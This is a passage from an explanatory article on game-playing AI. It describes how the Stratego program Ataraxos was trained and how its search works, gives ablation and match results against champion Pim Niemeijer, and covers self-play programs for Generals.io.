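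### How Ataraxos learned Stratego

The method needs a strong policy to start from. Ataraxos uses one network to place its pieces and another to choose moves, both trained by self-play without search. Sokota and colleagues tried searching during self-play, as AlphaZero does, but this produced games too slowly to be worthwhile.

The researchers controlled the training with two quantities, the strength of the pull toward the reference policy and the size of each update. Both were large at first, when the policy was weak, and shrank as it improved. The program stayed weak if the researchers reduced the pull too slowly. If they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast but soon became predictable, stopped improving, and was often easy to exploit.

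The move network also estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from what one player can see. During training this estimate helps judge moves, and the program learns only from the quarter of moves whose results differed most from the estimate. Skipping the other moves cut the time per training round by a factor of about 2.5 and made the final program stronger, though Sokota and colleagues do not fully explain why it became stronger.

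| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes | 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, then 4 |
| Training time | 2 to 3 months | 1 week, then 4 days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

Sokota and colleagues estimated DeepNash's cost themselves, relying partly on the memory of one of its developers. Even if their estimate were ten times too high, Ataraxos would still have cost far less than DeepNash.

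The last four days of training went to a third network, the belief network, which learned from self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what the program has seen. The program can use it to sample likely arrangements one piece at a time, so it serves the purpose of a range without listing $10^{33}$ probabilities.

### One move by Ataraxos

Suppose Ataraxos has 25 legal moves. It then takes these steps:

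1. Draw 40 possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. Pair each of the 25 moves with each of the 40 arrangements, which gives 1,000 rollouts.
3. In each rollout, make the chosen move, then let the move network play the next 39 moves for both sides.
4. Evaluate the final position of each rollout with the move network.
5. Average the 40 values for each move to get $\hat q$.
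6. Compute the new probabilities with the update rule and draw a move from them.

Each rollout fixes the hidden pieces, but the move network receives only the information available to the player to move. Neither simulated player can act on the other's hidden pieces, which avoids the strategy fusion that affects programs such as GIB. The final evaluation also uses only one player's view, whereas Stockfish evaluates Obscuro's leaves with the whole board visible. Using the same 40 arrangements for every move should also help, because an unusually favourable set raises all the estimates together and changes their order less than separate sets would.

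The 1,000 rollouts run the network about 40,000 times. On one H100, the whole search averages 1.26 seconds, which is faster than people play.

### How much the search adds

Sokota and colleagues varied the depth, the number of rollouts and other settings, and measured each version's strength.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 0.004 | 2,095 (2,091–2,100) |
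| 10 plies, 200 rollouts | 0.26 | 2,169 (2,153–2,186) |
| 40 plies, 200 rollouts | 0.50 | 2,189 (2,164–2,216) |
| 10 plies, 1,000 rollouts | 0.46 | 2,189 (2,165–2,215) |
| 40 plies, 1,000 rollouts | 1.26 | 2,218 (2,177–2,266) |
| 40 plies, 1,000 rollouts, arrangements weighted as if the opponent played at random | 1.07 | 2,148 (2,108–2,188) |
| 40 plies, 1,000 rollouts, no penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1.26 | 1,733 (1,701–1,761) |

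Full search adds 123 Elo points to Ataraxos's network, which means it scores about 67% against the network alone. In Go, search added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's network. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because Stratego players have to randomize, which narrows the rating gaps between them. But the difference is large enough to show that Ataraxos gets most of its strength from training. Most of the gain from search comes from the version that uses the least computation. Searching four times as deep with five times as many rollouts adds 49 points, and the uncertainty intervals for the two versions overlap slightly.

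The last row shows the result without the main limit on the update. Removing that limit would raise B's probability in the three-move example to more than 99.999%. It made the program 362 points weaker than the network with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had adapted to peculiarities of the move network that other opponents did not share.

Some of the best evidence from human play about search comes from Barrage Stratego, the version with eight pieces a side. Without search, Ataraxos beat the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world, each over 50 games. Its closest match was against the top-ranked player, Pim Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws. Counting draws as half a win, its score rose from 55% to 67%. That is about the gain expected from ratings in the full game, but with 50 games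 per match it is only 1.3 standard errors. Niemeijer had also had more practice against the program by the second match.

The same kind of search helped in card games. In Dou Di Zhu, Ataraxos with search beat its network alone by 0.107 ± 0.012 points a deal. In the cooperative game Hanabi, its average score rose with each additional player that used search.

### The matches in full Stratego

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of full Stratego against Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He had time to prepare between games, which took place over three weeks, and he knew the program would not adapt to his play. The Ataraxos archive, which has recordings of all 20 games, cites the view of Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion,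 that this was a large handicap for the program.

If the games were independent, a player no better than Niemeijer would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 4,000 attempts. The games were not independent, because Niemeijer was looking for weaknesses from game to game, but this should have helped him.

The researchers then let visitors to the 2025 world championship play against Ataraxos, which won 38 games and lost 2. DeepNash had won 68% of its games at the 2023 event, but this is only a rough comparison because the opponents were different. There was no direct match because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

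### What a single step gives up

Safe re-solving keeps a program's strategy from becoming more exploitable, and ReBeL and Student of Games come closer to an equilibrium as their networks improve and their searches run longer. Ataraxos has neither guarantee. Running more rollouts makes its estimates of one fixed policy's values more accurate, but does not account for how the opponent would respond to the new policy. Sokota and colleagues note that the possible improvement is limited because the search imitates only one training step. They suggest borrowing ideas from Obscuro's type of search to improve it further.

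The belief network adds another risk, because it predicts an opponent's pieces by assuming the opponent plays like Ataraxos. Someone who plays very differently may hold pieces that it considers unlikely. The researchers trained the network with random parts switched off to help it handle unfamiliar positions. Even with a belief that ignored the opponent's style of play, search rated 53 points above the network alone, which gives some reassurance.

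Evidence about exploitability comes only from much smaller games. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* reports that this kind of search reduced approximate exploitability in 3-by-3 Dark Hex and in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. In Stratego, Niemeijer tried seriously to find a weakness but had only 20 games, far fewer than the adversary that exposed KataGo's blind spot.

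### Generals.io: self-play alone

Generals.io is a browser game in which players expand their territory, gather armies and try to capture the opponent's general. Both players move at the same time and see only the area around their own land. A program described in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) first learned to imitate recorded games and then trained by self-play, with extra rewards to guide it.

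*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that does no search, unlike DeepStack, which Lisý and Schmid helped to create. It trains a transformer by self-play with an ordinary learning rule, using no human games and rewarding only wins and losses. It trains only on the moves with the highest advantage, a measure of how much better a move turned out than expected, which halves the computation in each training round. It plays with a running average of the network's recent weights, which was consistently stronger than the latest weights.

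Training took seven days on four GPUs. The program then played on the game's public one-against-one ladder for two months and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first margin is far too large to be luck, but the second is less certain, since two equal players would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.
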